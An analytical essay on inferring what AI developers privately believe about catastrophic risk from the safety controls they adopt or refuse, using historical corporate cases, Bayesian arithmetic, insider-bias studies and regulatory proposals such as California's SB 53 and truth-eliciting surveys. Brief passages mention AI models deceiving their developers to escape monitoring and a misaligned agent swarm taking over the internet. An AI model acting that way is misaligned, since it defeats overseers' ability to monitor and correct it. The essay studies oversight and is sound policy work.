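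Helen Toner, a former director, testified that she learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter. In 2015 Altman had wanted anything that might endanger humanity to need the board's approval. He may not have thought ChatGPT qualified, but the directors had no chance to disagree. Lopatto (2026) reported from the trial that Toner also called building AI models "more like alchemy than chemistry", meaning that there is no clear-cut way to test whether they are safe. A director who thinks this would not be much reassured to hear that a model had passed its review.

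Private doubts could also last a long time before outsiders saw any sign of them. Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about his concerns with Altman's leadership for about a year before the board removed Altman in November 2023, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

Testimony is weaker evidence than the old emails, because witnesses know what is at stake. Musk told the court that AI might end up "killing us all" if people tried to profit from it, but he owned a competing AI company. In February 2023, a year before suing, he wrote to Altman, who had complained about his public attacks. Musk apologized for causing hurt but added that "the fate of civilization is at stake", as Fortune (2026) reports. That message is better evidence, though Musk was still justifying himself to a rival.

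The trial record is also incomplete. The judge warned the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to SecurityWeek, so they had little reason to present documents about how likely the leaders thought a catastrophe was. Such documents could exist without having appeared in court.

### Hits, misses and undecidable cases

| Case | Visible control or signal | What the evidence later showed | Result |
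|---|---|---|---|
| Shell, 1989 | Higher platform, with warming given as the reason | An internal forecast of rising seas | Hit |
| Europipe and Mobil, 1990s | Allowances for storms or higher seas | Engineers took warming into account, but regulators were involved | Undecidable |
| Exxon, before 2007 | No climate warning to shareholders | Managers had received accurate forecasts | Miss |
| Tobacco, 1963 | Filters, but no health warnings | A senior lawyer considered nicotine addictive | Miss |
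| Asbestos, 1918 | Life insurers declined workers | The danger was real, but the known letters from manufacturers are later | Hit on the danger, undecidable on manufacturers' beliefs |
| Year 2000 | Very heavy spending | Few serious failures | Undecidable |
| OpenAI's structure, 2015 | A nonprofit | Founders feared that one person or company would control AGI | Hit |
| OpenAI's openness, 2016 | Shared research | Leaders expected to share less as the danger grew | Miss |
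| OpenAI's safety board | A review before release | Some models reportedly bypassed it, for unclear reasons | Undecidable |

Even when the method succeeded, it showed only what worried people, not how likely they thought it was. Two of its failures involved absent controls, which suggests that outsiders should be especially careful about treating silence or inaction as a sign that a firm isn't worried.

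The method's successes also look easier in hindsight. Reporters in 2015 knew that the seas were rising and went looking for signs that oil companies had expected it. An outsider in 1996 would have had to notice one line in the specifications for a gas field and realize that it mattered.

### Why the record can't give a false-alarm rate

To judge the method properly, we would need to know how often it leads us to conclude that a company is worried when it isn't. We can't learn this from the historical record, because internal documents mostly become public after a product has hurt people and the victims have sued.

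In an invented example, 200 companies take the same expensive precaution. Half are worried about their product, and the other half only want to please customers. Over the next 20 years, the product causes serious harm at 20 of the worried companies and two of the others, and lawsuits make the files of all 22 public. A historian reading those files would find that 20 of the 22 companies, or 91%, were worried. The true figure for all 200 is 50%, but the historian sees the files of only two of the 100 companies that weren't worried.

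The record also tends to omit worried companies whose precautions worked, because they had no accident to be sued over. We therefore know little about the companies with the most effective controls.

Internal documents can also become public without a lawsuit. The Los Angeles Times (2015) found many of its Exxon documents in archives, including one at a museum in Calgary. But its reporters chose Exxon because climate change had become a public concern. The OpenAI emails avoid part of this selection problem because they became public after the founders fell out, not because a model had caused a catastrophe. They still come from a single company, and lawyers on both sides chose the exhibits to win an argument about charity and control.

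A fair test would choose companies before anyone knew how their products would turn out, then examine every company's files. The study of directors' insurance before flotations came closer, because it had confidential records both for companies whose shares later rose and for those whose shares fell. Nobody has comparable records of what companies believed about catastrophes.

Although the record is biased, the tobacco case is enough to prove that a company can know its product is dangerous while adopting few visible controls. But more cases like it wouldn't tell us how often a company whose controls suggest alarm privately believes the risk is low.

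## Combining the evidence into a forecast

Nobody knows how often companies with little fear of catastrophe adopt expensive controls, so an outsider who bases a forecast on controls has to guess. The guess is used to calculate a *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. If 80% of worried companies and 50% of unworried ones would adopt a control, adoption has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 divided by 0.5, or 1.6. If the two percentages were equal, the ratio would be 1 and adoption would not change the forecast.

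### From a prior to a forecast

The outsider starts by stating a hypothesis that specifies the people, the harm and the dates. The hypothesis could be that on December 31, 2026, most directors of a certain developer privately believe there is at least a 10% chance that AI will kill at least a million people before 2040. Unclear questions cause arguments later. For example, *Introducing LEAP*, which presented a panel of AI experts and forecasters, reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, and a reader objected that this summary might well have misreported the answers.

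The outsider next chooses a *prior*, the probability they give the hypothesis before looking at the controls. Suppose it is 30%. If they based it on interviews with the company's leaders, they can't count those interviews again as evidence.

The rule for updating uses odds, meaning the probability that the hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

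Suppose the developer has adopted three controls, each with a ratio of 1.6. The old odds are 0.3 divided by 0.7, or 0.43. Multiplying by 1.6 three times gives odds of 1.76, or a probability of about 64%.

This result depends heavily on the guess that 50% of calm companies would adopt each control. If 70% would, the forecast is 39%, and if 30% would, it is 89%. We can't determine from the historical cases which figure is right, because lawsuits rarely expose the files of companies that had little to fear. The outsider should therefore report this range along with the 64%.

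### Controls with a shared cause

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the company decided on each control separately. Controls with a shared cause count as at most one piece of evidence. If one new law required all three, worried and calm companies would both comply, so the ratios would be 1 and the forecast would stay at 30%. If all three came from a single publicity plan, which 80% of worried companies and 50% of calm ones would adopt, the outsider would have seen only one decision and the forecast would be 41%.

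An outsider often can't tell whether the three controls share a cause. Suppose there is an even chance that the company makes all three decisions through one plan. A worried company then adopts all three controls with probability 0.656, the average of 0.8 and 0.8³. For a calm company, the probability is 0.3125, the average of 0.5 and 0.5³. The ratio is 2.1, and the forecast is 47%. This is closer to the 41% forecast for a single plan than to the 64% forecast for independent decisions, because seeing all three controls together makes a single plan more likely.

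OpenAI's High ratings for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 are a real example, and together they count as little more than one signal.

### Controls the company refused

Refusing a precaution usually has a likelihood ratio below one. Suppose the developer also turned down a six-month delay that would have cost it $2 billion. If 60% of worried companies and 90% of unworried ones would have refused, the ratio is 0.67. The 64% forecast falls to 54%, and the 41% forecast to 31%.

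The ratio moves closer to 1 if worried companies have their own reasons to refuse, such as expecting a rival to build the same system anyway. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that a few scientists and chief executives have called creating AI a moral imperative, and someone who believes that could refuse a delay despite a high risk estimate. If 85% of worried companies would refuse, the ratio is 0.94 and the 64% forecast falls only to 62%. Forecasters should leave out insurance that nobody offered, because the company had nothing to refuse.

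### Beliefs, actions and outcomes

The forecast in the example so far covers only what a company's leaders believe. Different controls help to forecast what the company will do next and whether a catastrophe will happen.

| What the outsider wants to forecast | Controls that help most | Controls that help little |
|---|---|---|
| What the leaders believe | Costly voluntary controls against one named harm, and costly controls they refused | Controls that a law or customers required |
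| What the company will do next | Legal duties, contracts with fixed dates, release rules it has already followed at a cost | Pledges it can cheaply withdraw |
| What will happen | Safeguards that outsiders have tested, and gates that publish test results | Budgets and warnings that reveal worry but not whether the safeguards work |

A law that requires every developer to publish a safety framework is a good reason to expect them to do so next year, but it isn't evidence of what their leaders fear.

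A large change in what we think leaders believe may hardly change our forecast of a catastrophe. Suppose an outsider puts the chance of a catastrophe at 5%, and thinks leaders would be worried in 49% of the cases where one is coming and 29% of the cases where it isn't, consistent with the 30% prior probability of worry. Learning for certain that the leaders are worried would raise the forecast from 5% to about 8%. The three controls, which raised the probability of worry from 30% to 64%, would raise the forecast only to 6.5%. The controls might also prevent some catastrophes, which would lower the forecast again.

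### Do insiders know better?

The 49% and 29% represent how well leaders can foresee a catastrophe. Insiders see test results early, which is a reason to give their beliefs more weight, but they are not a random sample of people who understand AI.

In a comment on the essay *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees*, an OpenAI employee wrote that many people worried about extinction refuse to join the company, and that people who care a lot often become stressed and leave. This is one person's impression, but such selection could have a large effect on the average risk estimate among staff. Suppose 1,000 researchers could work at a developer. Half put the chance of catastrophe at 20% and half at 2%, so the average is 11%. If 10% of the worried half and 40% of the other half take jobs there, the average among staff is 5.6%, even though nobody has learned anything new about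 the risk.

Selection can also bring in worried people. Joe Carlsmith, who writes about AI risk, joined Anthropic to help design how its Claude models should behave. He wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that he saw a double-digit probability of AI destroying humanity's future, but had the impression that he was substantially more worried about AI pursuing the wrong goals than the typical Anthropic leader or employee. An outsider who took his estimate as the company's would probably overestimate the risk the company sees.

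Working at a developer can change people's views, too. Carlsmith warned that a company can become an echo chamber, and that owning its shares can make employees less willing to push for things that would hurt its business. He published many of his views before joining, so outsiders can compare them with his later writing. A change after joining is more informative than the average level of worry among staff, because selection at hiring can't explain it. A change towards greater worry would be especially convincing, because it would run against his financial interest.

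Employees may also lack the private information that outsiders assume they have. The essay on irresponsible companies describes a company where recognizing a 10% risk of extinction requires three facts, each known to a different team, and the teams don't talk to each other. Every employee could honestly give a low estimate, and averaging their estimates would not reveal the danger.

### What happens when employees bet

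Some companies run internal *prediction markets*, in which employees trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. A contract's price is roughly the probability that traders assign to the event, so researchers can compare insiders' beliefs with what happened.

*Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) studied Google's internal prediction markets from 2005 to 2007. The 1,463 employees who traded used an artificial currency that Google converted into raffle tickets. On average, they overpriced outcomes that were good for Google by 10 percentage points. In markets with two possible outcomes, contracts on the good one traded at an average of 46% but paid off only about 20% of the time. New employees tended to bet more optimistically, and the bias was stronger when Google's share price had just risen.

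*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) compared prediction markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries. Google's optimism came mainly from markets on whether projects would finish on time, which employees could influence. Members of a project's team and their friends were more likely to bet on its success. Longer-serving engineers at headquarters were less optimistic and made more money. The paper found almost no bias at Koch, where employees bet on outside events such as commodity prices and elections. The 2013 draft also found optimism at Ford, but the abstract of the published version (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015) mentions it only at Google.

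Despite these biases, the markets were useful. Ford's market predicted weekly car sales with a 25% lower squared error than the company's expert, though the sample was too small to rule out chance. The optimism in Google's market had almost disappeared by the end of the period, as experienced traders bet against it. Employees could also be frank. Google failed for six quarters in a row to hire a senior executive for a new project, as traders had expected. Another executive told staff that the betting had been "extremely harsh" and that management had changed its plans. Google met the target that quarter.

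An AI developer's staff judging their own safeguards are much like Google's staff judging their own deadlines. An outsider should therefore give less weight to the views of the team that built a safeguard than to those of experienced colleagues elsewhere in the company. But we can't assume that optimism about AI safety will fade as optimism did at Google, where traders in the company's internal prediction markets learned their results every quarter. Nobody has had such regular feedback on forecasts of AI catastrophes, and nobody could collect on a correct bet that humans will go extinct.

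The Google data also show that colleagues' opinions are not independent. Cowgill and colleagues found that people who shared an office held the most similar positions, and that the similarity declined with distance across a floor. Employees on different floors held positions no more similar than those of employees in different cities. Google moved people about every 90 days, which helped the researchers show that the similarity wasn't just a result of like-minded people sitting together. If an outsider interviews five members of one safety team, their answers may provide little more information than one member's would.

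### Insiders and outside forecasters on AI progress

Anthropic's staff expect much faster progress than the public does. Sacher and colleagues found that over half of them think AI could do at least 80% of their current job by 2030, while only 5% of US workers think so about theirs. The public sample had 10,980 adults (Zhou 2026, *How AI Is Reshaping Work*), so chance can't explain a gap this wide.

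The gap between insiders and outside experts is harder to measure because they answered different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May 2026 survey about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100 and, if so, a 50% chance that this would happen by 2050. Together, these imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, gave a median date of 2047.

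These forecasters may disagree with Anthropic's staff less than it seems, although their dates are much later. Most of the staff (91%) expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but AI could make such a discovery long before it can do every office job.

Some evidence suggests that insiders know more about near-term progress. The Forecasting Research Institute asked people to predict the longest software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median answers were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR estimated the figure for Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Most of the progress the forecasters expected by December had already happened, and Anthropic's staff had been using the model since February.

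Outside forecasters have also raised their expectations. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters' average estimate of AI's impact by 2040 rose from 7.50 to 7.89 on a ten-point scale, where 8 means an impact comparable to electricity's, and experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06. This is mild evidence that insiders were right to expect more, although both groups could still be expecting too much.

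But knowing more about capabilities doesn't make someone a better judge of danger. In the same survey, 70% of superforecasters and 58% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42% of the public. People can expect faster progress without expecting more harm. An outsider should therefore give insiders' views more weight on what next year's models will be able to do than on whether those models will cause a catastrophe.

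### Recording and scoring the forecast

Forecasts about AI go out of date quickly. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster moved their median date for a major AI milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, only three months after the group published its model. The milestone was AI so useful that a leading developer would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for programming. The later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier again.

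An outsider should record the date of each forecast, the exact hypothesis, the prior, the two probabilities behind each likelihood ratio, and any controls that may share a cause. If someone later learns what the leaders believed, the outsider can score the forecast by squaring the difference between its probability and the truth (1 if the hypothesis was true, 0 if it was false), with lower scores being better.

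| Forecast | Score if the leaders were worried | Score if they weren't |
|---|---|---|
| 30%, the prior | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 41%, counting the controls once | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 64%, counting them three times | 0.13 | 0.41 |

A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because a good average may only mean that the questions were easy. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gives the example of predicting whether the sun will rise tomorrow, where even a perfect record is unimpressive. The outsider should therefore compare several forecasters on the same questions.

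Leaders' beliefs may also stay secret for decades. In the meantime, the outsider can forecast decisions that will soon become public, such as whether the developer will delay its next model. If these forecasts are often wrong, that suggests the outsider misunderstands the company, though a good record doesn't prove that the forecasts of belief are accurate.

### Errors that a record can expose

| Error | Effect on the forecast | How it shows |
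|---|---|---|
| Counting one announcement twice | A company's statement and a news report about it give 52% instead of 41% | Both entries lead back to the same document |
| Reading only adopted controls | Three adopted controls give 64%, but including two that the company rejected gives 22% | The record contains no refusals |
| Ignoring dates | A 2023 pledge counts as evidence of beliefs in 2026, although the company has since withdrawn it | Entries have no dates, or are much older than the belief in question |
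| Choosing the hypothesis afterwards | The evidence always seems to fit | The outsider wrote the hypothesis after seeing the controls, or kept changing it |

The 22% estimate is based on the assumption that 80% of worried companies and 50% of calm ones would adopt each of the five controls. Each rejection then has a likelihood ratio of 0.2 divided by 0.5, or 0.4. On average, worried companies would adopt four of the five controls and calm ones two and a half, so adopting only three lowers the probability that the company is worried below the 30% prior.

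An outsider who decides which fear to test for after seeing a company's controls can find convincing evidence of a fear that its leaders don't have. Suppose the outsider considers ten possible harms, each with three controls of its own, and the leaders aren't worried about any of them. If the company has an independent 50% chance of adopting each control for unrelated reasons, the chance that it adopts all three for at least one harm is about 74%. If the outsider then picks that harm, they would wrongly conclude that the leaders fear it. If the outsider had chosen one harm in advance, the chance of seeing all three of its controls would have been only 12.5%.

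## Using the evidence in regulation

A regulator can act on a forecast of what a developer believes even when the forecast is too uncertain to prove anything. Suppose a regulator has the staff to inspect only one of two developers, and thinks there is a 40% chance that the first is hiding a serious worry about its models and a 10% chance that the second is. Inspecting the first makes sense, and if the inspectors find nothing, they have lost a few weeks of work. But fining the first developer on the same evidence would probably punish a company that had hidden nothing.

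### What an inferred estimate can support

An inspection has its own break-even probability. If the inspection costs $200,000 and finding a hidden worry is worth $5 million to the public (both figures are invented), the regulator should inspect whenever it thinks the chance of finding one is above 4%.

Inferred estimates can also help a regulator notice contradictions. Anthropic told investors that its ability to measure whether its models are aligned "may decline". If a confidential report to California described the same measurements as dependable, officials would have good reason to ask which account Anthropic's managers believed.

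Knowing about a company's controls also helps a regulator ask better questions. A regulator could ask Anthropic which test results led it to review Mythos Preview for 24 hours before staff used it, and how likely damage would have had to seem for the review to last a week. These questions are harder to answer vaguely than whether the model is safe, to which a company can easily say "yes". Similarly, Amodei writes that he thinks AI can be built safely and that if Anthropic came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". A regulator could ask him how likely disaster would have to seem for Anthropic to believe otherwise.

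An inferred estimate can't justify a penalty, because it depends on a guess about the company's private loss. A public estimate of 1% from the developer in the first break-even example would look like a lie if an accident would cost the company $20 billion, but like an exaggeration of the risk if it would cost $900 billion. Because California exempts reasonable mistakes made in good faith, the state would also need documents or witnesses showing what managers believed when they made the statement.

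### When caution counts as an admission

If regulators treat precautions as signs of guilt, companies will take fewer of them. Suppose a control costs $100 million, and a company expects it to save $5 billion multiplied by the company's risk estimate. The company will adopt the control if its estimate is at least 2%. If adoption also prompts an investigation that costs the company $50 million, the minimum rises to 3%, and companies with estimates between 2% and 3% no longer adopt the control. Adoption is then stronger evidence that a company is worried, but the public is less safe because fewer companies take the precaution.

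Rewarding controls causes the opposite problem. Even a company that saw no risk would adopt a control if the reward exceeded its cost, and companies would look for the cheapest version that qualifies. The Future of Life Institute reports that five developers published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but that the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear decision-makers. Companies writing mainly for the regulator might produce such frameworks, though a sincere company could also struggle to put numbers on its thresholds.

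A regulator can reduce both problems by selecting some developers for inspection at random and the rest by their size or computing power. Adopting a new safeguard would then hardly change a developer's chance of being inspected.

American courts have long dealt with a similar problem. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars using a measure taken after an injury, which would have made the injury less likely, to prove negligence, other culpable conduct, a defective product or the need for a warning. If a shop fits a handrail after a customer falls on its stairs, the customer can't use the handrail to prove that the shop was careless.

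The committee that drafted the rule gave two reasons for it. The first was that a repair isn't necessarily an admission of fault, because the injury could have been a mere accident or partly the victim's own doing. The committee cited Baron Bramwell, an English judge who in 1869 rejected the idea that people must have been foolish in the past just because they have since learned better. This is the identification problem again, since the same repair fits several beliefs about the past. The committee thought this reason too weak to justify the rule alone, because a repair might still be some evidence of fault. It put more weight on the second reason, which was to avoid discouraging people from making things safer.

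The rule has exceptions. A court may admit evidence of a later measure to challenge a witness's credibility. It may also admit the evidence to prove ownership, control or the feasibility of a precaution, if the parties dispute that point. In one case the committee cites, a court let the jury hear that Boeing had redesigned a part after a crash, because the redesign showed that a safer design was possible. A defendant can usually keep such evidence out by conceding the disputed point.

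The rule would give AI developers little protection for the controls that interest outsiders most, because it covers only measures taken after the harm, as a 1997 amendment made clear. If someone used Claude Opus 4 in an attack in 2027, the rule would not stop the victims' lawyers from presenting the ASL-3 safeguards of 2025 as evidence that Anthropic had foreseen the danger. The judge could still exclude that evidence if it was more likely to prejudice or confuse the jury than to inform them.

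Rule 407 concerns evidence in court, so it doesn't stop a regulator from asking about a new safeguard. A regulator that wanted to encourage safeguards could promise never to treat one as proof of fault, whether the company adopted it before or after an accident.

### When companies would rather not know

Badly designed rules can also discourage a company from learning about its own risks. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a flaw that would cause $1 billion of harm. A $5 million test would reveal the flaw, and fixing it would cost $50 million.

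A company that must pay for any harm it causes, whether or not it was careless, will run the test. Testing has an expected cost of $5 million plus a tenth of $50 million, or $10 million. Fixing the model without testing would cost $50 million, and ignoring the problem would cost an expected $100 million.

Now suppose the company is liable only for flaws it knew about. If it doesn't test, it never learns of any flaws and pays nothing, so it saves $10 million while the public faces an expected loss of $100 million. Courts can remove this incentive by treating the failure to run a reasonable test as negligence. But the incentive returns if the harm is more than the company can pay for, because the company then bears only part of the damage.

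Compulsory disclosure can have a similar effect. Suppose a test has a 90% chance of a good result, which would earn the company $10 million in extra sales, and a 10% chance of a bad one, which would cost it $300 million. If the company must publish the result, testing lowers its expected sales by $21 million ($30 million minus $9 million), before the cost of the test itself. If it can keep a bad result private, it expects to gain $9 million from testing, which is more than the test's $5 million cost, and it may also fix any flaw it finds. Compulsory disclosure therefore leaves customers better informed only if the company has test results to disclose.

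The obvious solution is to require companies to run the test and publish the result. The regulator then has to specify the test in enough detail that a company can't choose one that is unlikely to find anything.

### Duties and gaps in the present rules

California's rules leave most of that choice to the developer. The table lists large developers' main reporting duties under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

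| What the developer must provide | When | Who sees it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Reviewed yearly, with any material change published and justified within 30 days | The public | The developer sets its own thresholds |
| Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results | By the time it releases a new or substantially changed model | The public, apart from redactions | The developer designs the assessments |
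| Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses | The Office of Emergency Services | The public sees nothing |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | The Office of Emergency Services | Most near misses don't count |

A developer must also warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The framework must explain how the developer manages the risk of a model evading oversight inside the company. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) connects this provision to growing concern about such behavior.

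The definition of an incident is narrow. It covers theft of a model, tampering with it, or loss of control over it if someone is injured or killed as a result, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. An event that causes no harm counts only if a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A model that broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone would probably not count unless it had also deceived its developer in this way. From 2027 the state will publish yearly summaries of incidents without naming the companies.

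The bill was stronger before the legislature amended it. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the amendments made assessments of internal use confidential, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. A developer that would lose $50 million in sales by accurately describing a bad test result could profit from misleading the public once, even if it were certain to pay the maximum penalty.

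The special whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining at Anthropic, might not have qualified, although California also has a general whistleblower law.

Some lesser-known provisions could help an investigator. A developer that redacts a published document must say what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Large developers must also give safety staff an anonymous way to report dangers internally, and show these reports to officers and directors every quarter. An investigator could use records of these reports to prove what directors had been told by a certain date, but not whether they believed it.

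*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, argues that transparency alone is not enough. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) is more positive and describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later policies. Under the law, developers design their own precautions and government can check their claims. The paper also recommends that California improve its ability to evaluate models, make sure it hears enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Several of the paper's contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives the reports, so they know the subject well, but some have a stake in it.

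Under the European Union's code of practice, the AI Office receives a fuller Model Report than the public sees. But the Future of Life Institute classes the code as a voluntary commitment, so a developer's decision to sign may reflect how small a burden it expects the code to be.

US federal policy also relies on promises. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in 2026 pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The documents each company lets its evaluators read and publish will determine what outsiders can learn from that pledge.

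### Asking the companies

A direct question can specify the person, the harm and the period, which an outsider has to guess when inferring a belief from a control. But a company has to pay for a control and can give a false answer for almost nothing, so the two kinds of evidence are most useful together.

The Future of Life Institute sent developers 34 questions for its 2026 index. Sixteen were about whistleblowing; nine about safety practices, frameworks and teams; six about outside testing before release; and three about internal use. The topics did not include the company's own estimate of how likely a catastrophe is.

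Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the survey, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. The five that answered also received the five highest overall scores, from a C+ for Anthropic down to a D- for Z.ai, whose 0.88 out of 4.3 was barely above Alibaba Cloud's 0.87. Taking part in the survey was itself one of the 37 indicators, and the answers gave the reviewers more material to credit, so this pattern doesn't show that careful companies are more willing to answer.

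A regulator could require every developer to answer, but to get honest answers it would also need to check them against internal records or reward honesty.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes that each frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess its models and how it trains them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that some bank regulators place alongside a bank's staff.

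That essay appeared in September. On November 30, Amodei included embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation. The other four are mandatory risk assessments, testing and auditing, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that federal legislation has largely stalled. Democrats, whose leaders have called for an AI bill, take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but the White House may resist.

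Anthropic announced in October that it had started giving this access to a team from METR. Two of METR's publications show the difference it made. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which was done under older terms and published on October 20, was based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but removed nothing. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), the evaluators saw far more, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative.

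Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say where redactions mattered. Readers therefore got a better-informed judgment but less of the evidence behind it. A regulator with access to the full text could check whether the evidence supported the judgment without publishing anything a rival could use.

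Evaluators can also stop outsiders from reading too much into a disagreement. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators who thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed its research threshold by mid-July also agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models was low. Someone who knew only about the disagreement over the threshold might have suspected the company of hiding a much higher risk estimate.

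Even an embedded evaluator may not find out what the directors believe. If no director has written down a probability, the evaluator has to ask for one, and the answer could be as guarded as a public statement. Managers who know that evaluators read their messages may also put less in writing.

### Paying for honest answers

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, suggests using financial incentives to get honest answers. Government would promise to pay for damage from disasters too large for any insurer or developer to cover, as it has for some nuclear accidents. In return, developers would pay a fee each time they trained a model above a set size. Trout wants this fee to reflect risk, unlike the government's fee for nuclear plants, which depended only on maximum power output, so an operator couldn't lower it by running its plant more safely.

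A government agency would estimate how bad each type of disaster would be, and a yearly survey would estimate how likely each one was. If the survey put the chance of a $100 billion disaster from a training run at 0.1%, a fee equal to the expected loss would be $100 million. The respondents would include independent experts and developers. A developer that skipped the survey could not train a new frontier model until it had taken part in the next one. Developers could reveal how risky they thought their work was without revealing the technical secrets behind that view.

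But developers would pay less if they understated the risk. Trout would counter this with the *Bayesian Truth Serum*, a scoring method Prelec published in 2004. For a yes-or-no question, it works as follows.

1. Each expert answers a question, such as whether a model of a certain size has more than a 1% chance of contributing to a disaster within five years.
2. Each expert also predicts what share of the others will say yes.
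3. The organizer calculates the actual share giving each answer and the average predicted share (using the geometric mean, which multiplies the predictions together instead of adding them).
4. Each expert receives a score for the answer they gave:

score = ln(actual share ÷ average predicted share)

The score is positive if the answer is more common than the group predicted and negative if it is less common. A separate payment for accurate predictions gives experts a reason to take the second question seriously.

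The following example shows why the scoring rewards honesty. Suppose the experts know that the evidence in their field points either to danger, in which case 60% of them privately believe the answer is yes, or to safety, in which case 20% do. They consider the two equally likely before looking at their own evidence. An expert who then concludes "yes" should put the chance that the evidence points to danger at 75%, and so expect 50% of the others to say yes. An expert who concludes "no" should put that chance at one third, and so expect 33% of the others to say yes. If everyone answers honestly, the scores are as follows.

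| The evidence points to | Share saying yes | Average prediction | Score for yes | Score for no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | 60% | 43% | +0.34 | −0.34 |
| Safety | 20% | 36% | −0.59 | +0.24 |

Experts expect to score higher by answering honestly, whether they believe "yes" or "no". An expert who believes "yes" expects 0.75 × 0.34 − 0.25 × 0.59, or about +0.11, for saying so and −0.19 for saying "no". An expert who believes "no" expects +0.05 for saying so and −0.28 for saying "yes".

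This works because people judge what others believe partly from their own beliefs. A worried expert has seen evidence that probably worried some colleagues too, and therefore expects worry to be more common than the average respondent predicts. The organizer can pay everyone as soon as the survey closes, without waiting to see whether the disaster happens, so the method can cover human extinction, which a prediction market can't.

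The payments would have to be large to outweigh a developer's interest in lower fees. In the example, a worried expert gives up about 0.30 points by lying. If the lie would save a developer $1 million, each point would have to be worth more than $3.3 million. Trout also offers a cheaper solution, which is to ignore a developer's own answer when calculating its fee.

Collusion could defeat either version. Suppose five developers are surveyed, and each reassuring answer lowers every other developer's fee by $1 million. If all five agree to understate the risk, each saves $4 million. A developer that breaks the agreement still saves $4 million and raises each rival's fee by $1 million, so the agreement may collapse. Trout proposes making a collapse more likely by fining colluders heavily and rewarding anyone who reports them.

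If every respondent joined the agreement, all would say "no" and predict that everyone else would too. The actual and predicted shares would both be 100%, so everyone would score zero, which carries no penalty. They would lose the small reward for honesty, but the developers' fees would fall to almost nothing. Trout therefore wants the great majority of respondents to be independent experts with no stake in the fees.

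The experts could also spoil the method without agreeing to lie. If they polled each other beforehand and learned that 60% would say yes, they would all predict 60%. Both answers would then score zero, so the scoring would no longer reward honesty over lying. Trout would ban respondents from running such polls just before the survey.

Experts can also answer honestly and still be wrong. Before the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models, specialists expected AI to more than double novices' success rate, and a survey like this could have paid them for that mistaken forecast. The calculation assumes that experts agree on what the possibilities are and how likely each was to begin with, which is doubtful for a subject as disputed as AI catastrophe. Trout says that the available studies fit the theory but that the method needs more testing.

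### From a question to an investigation

A regulator should ask for the estimate before it analyzes the company's conduct. Otherwise it may choose the question to fit a suspicion it already has. The question should also be specific. In September 2026, Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a misaligned swarm of AI agents could be able to take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A regulator could ask each director of every developer how likely it is that AI agents will have this ability by the end of 2027, and how likely it is that they will cause that much damage by then. SB 53 doesn't require anyone to answer, so California would have to add that requirement.

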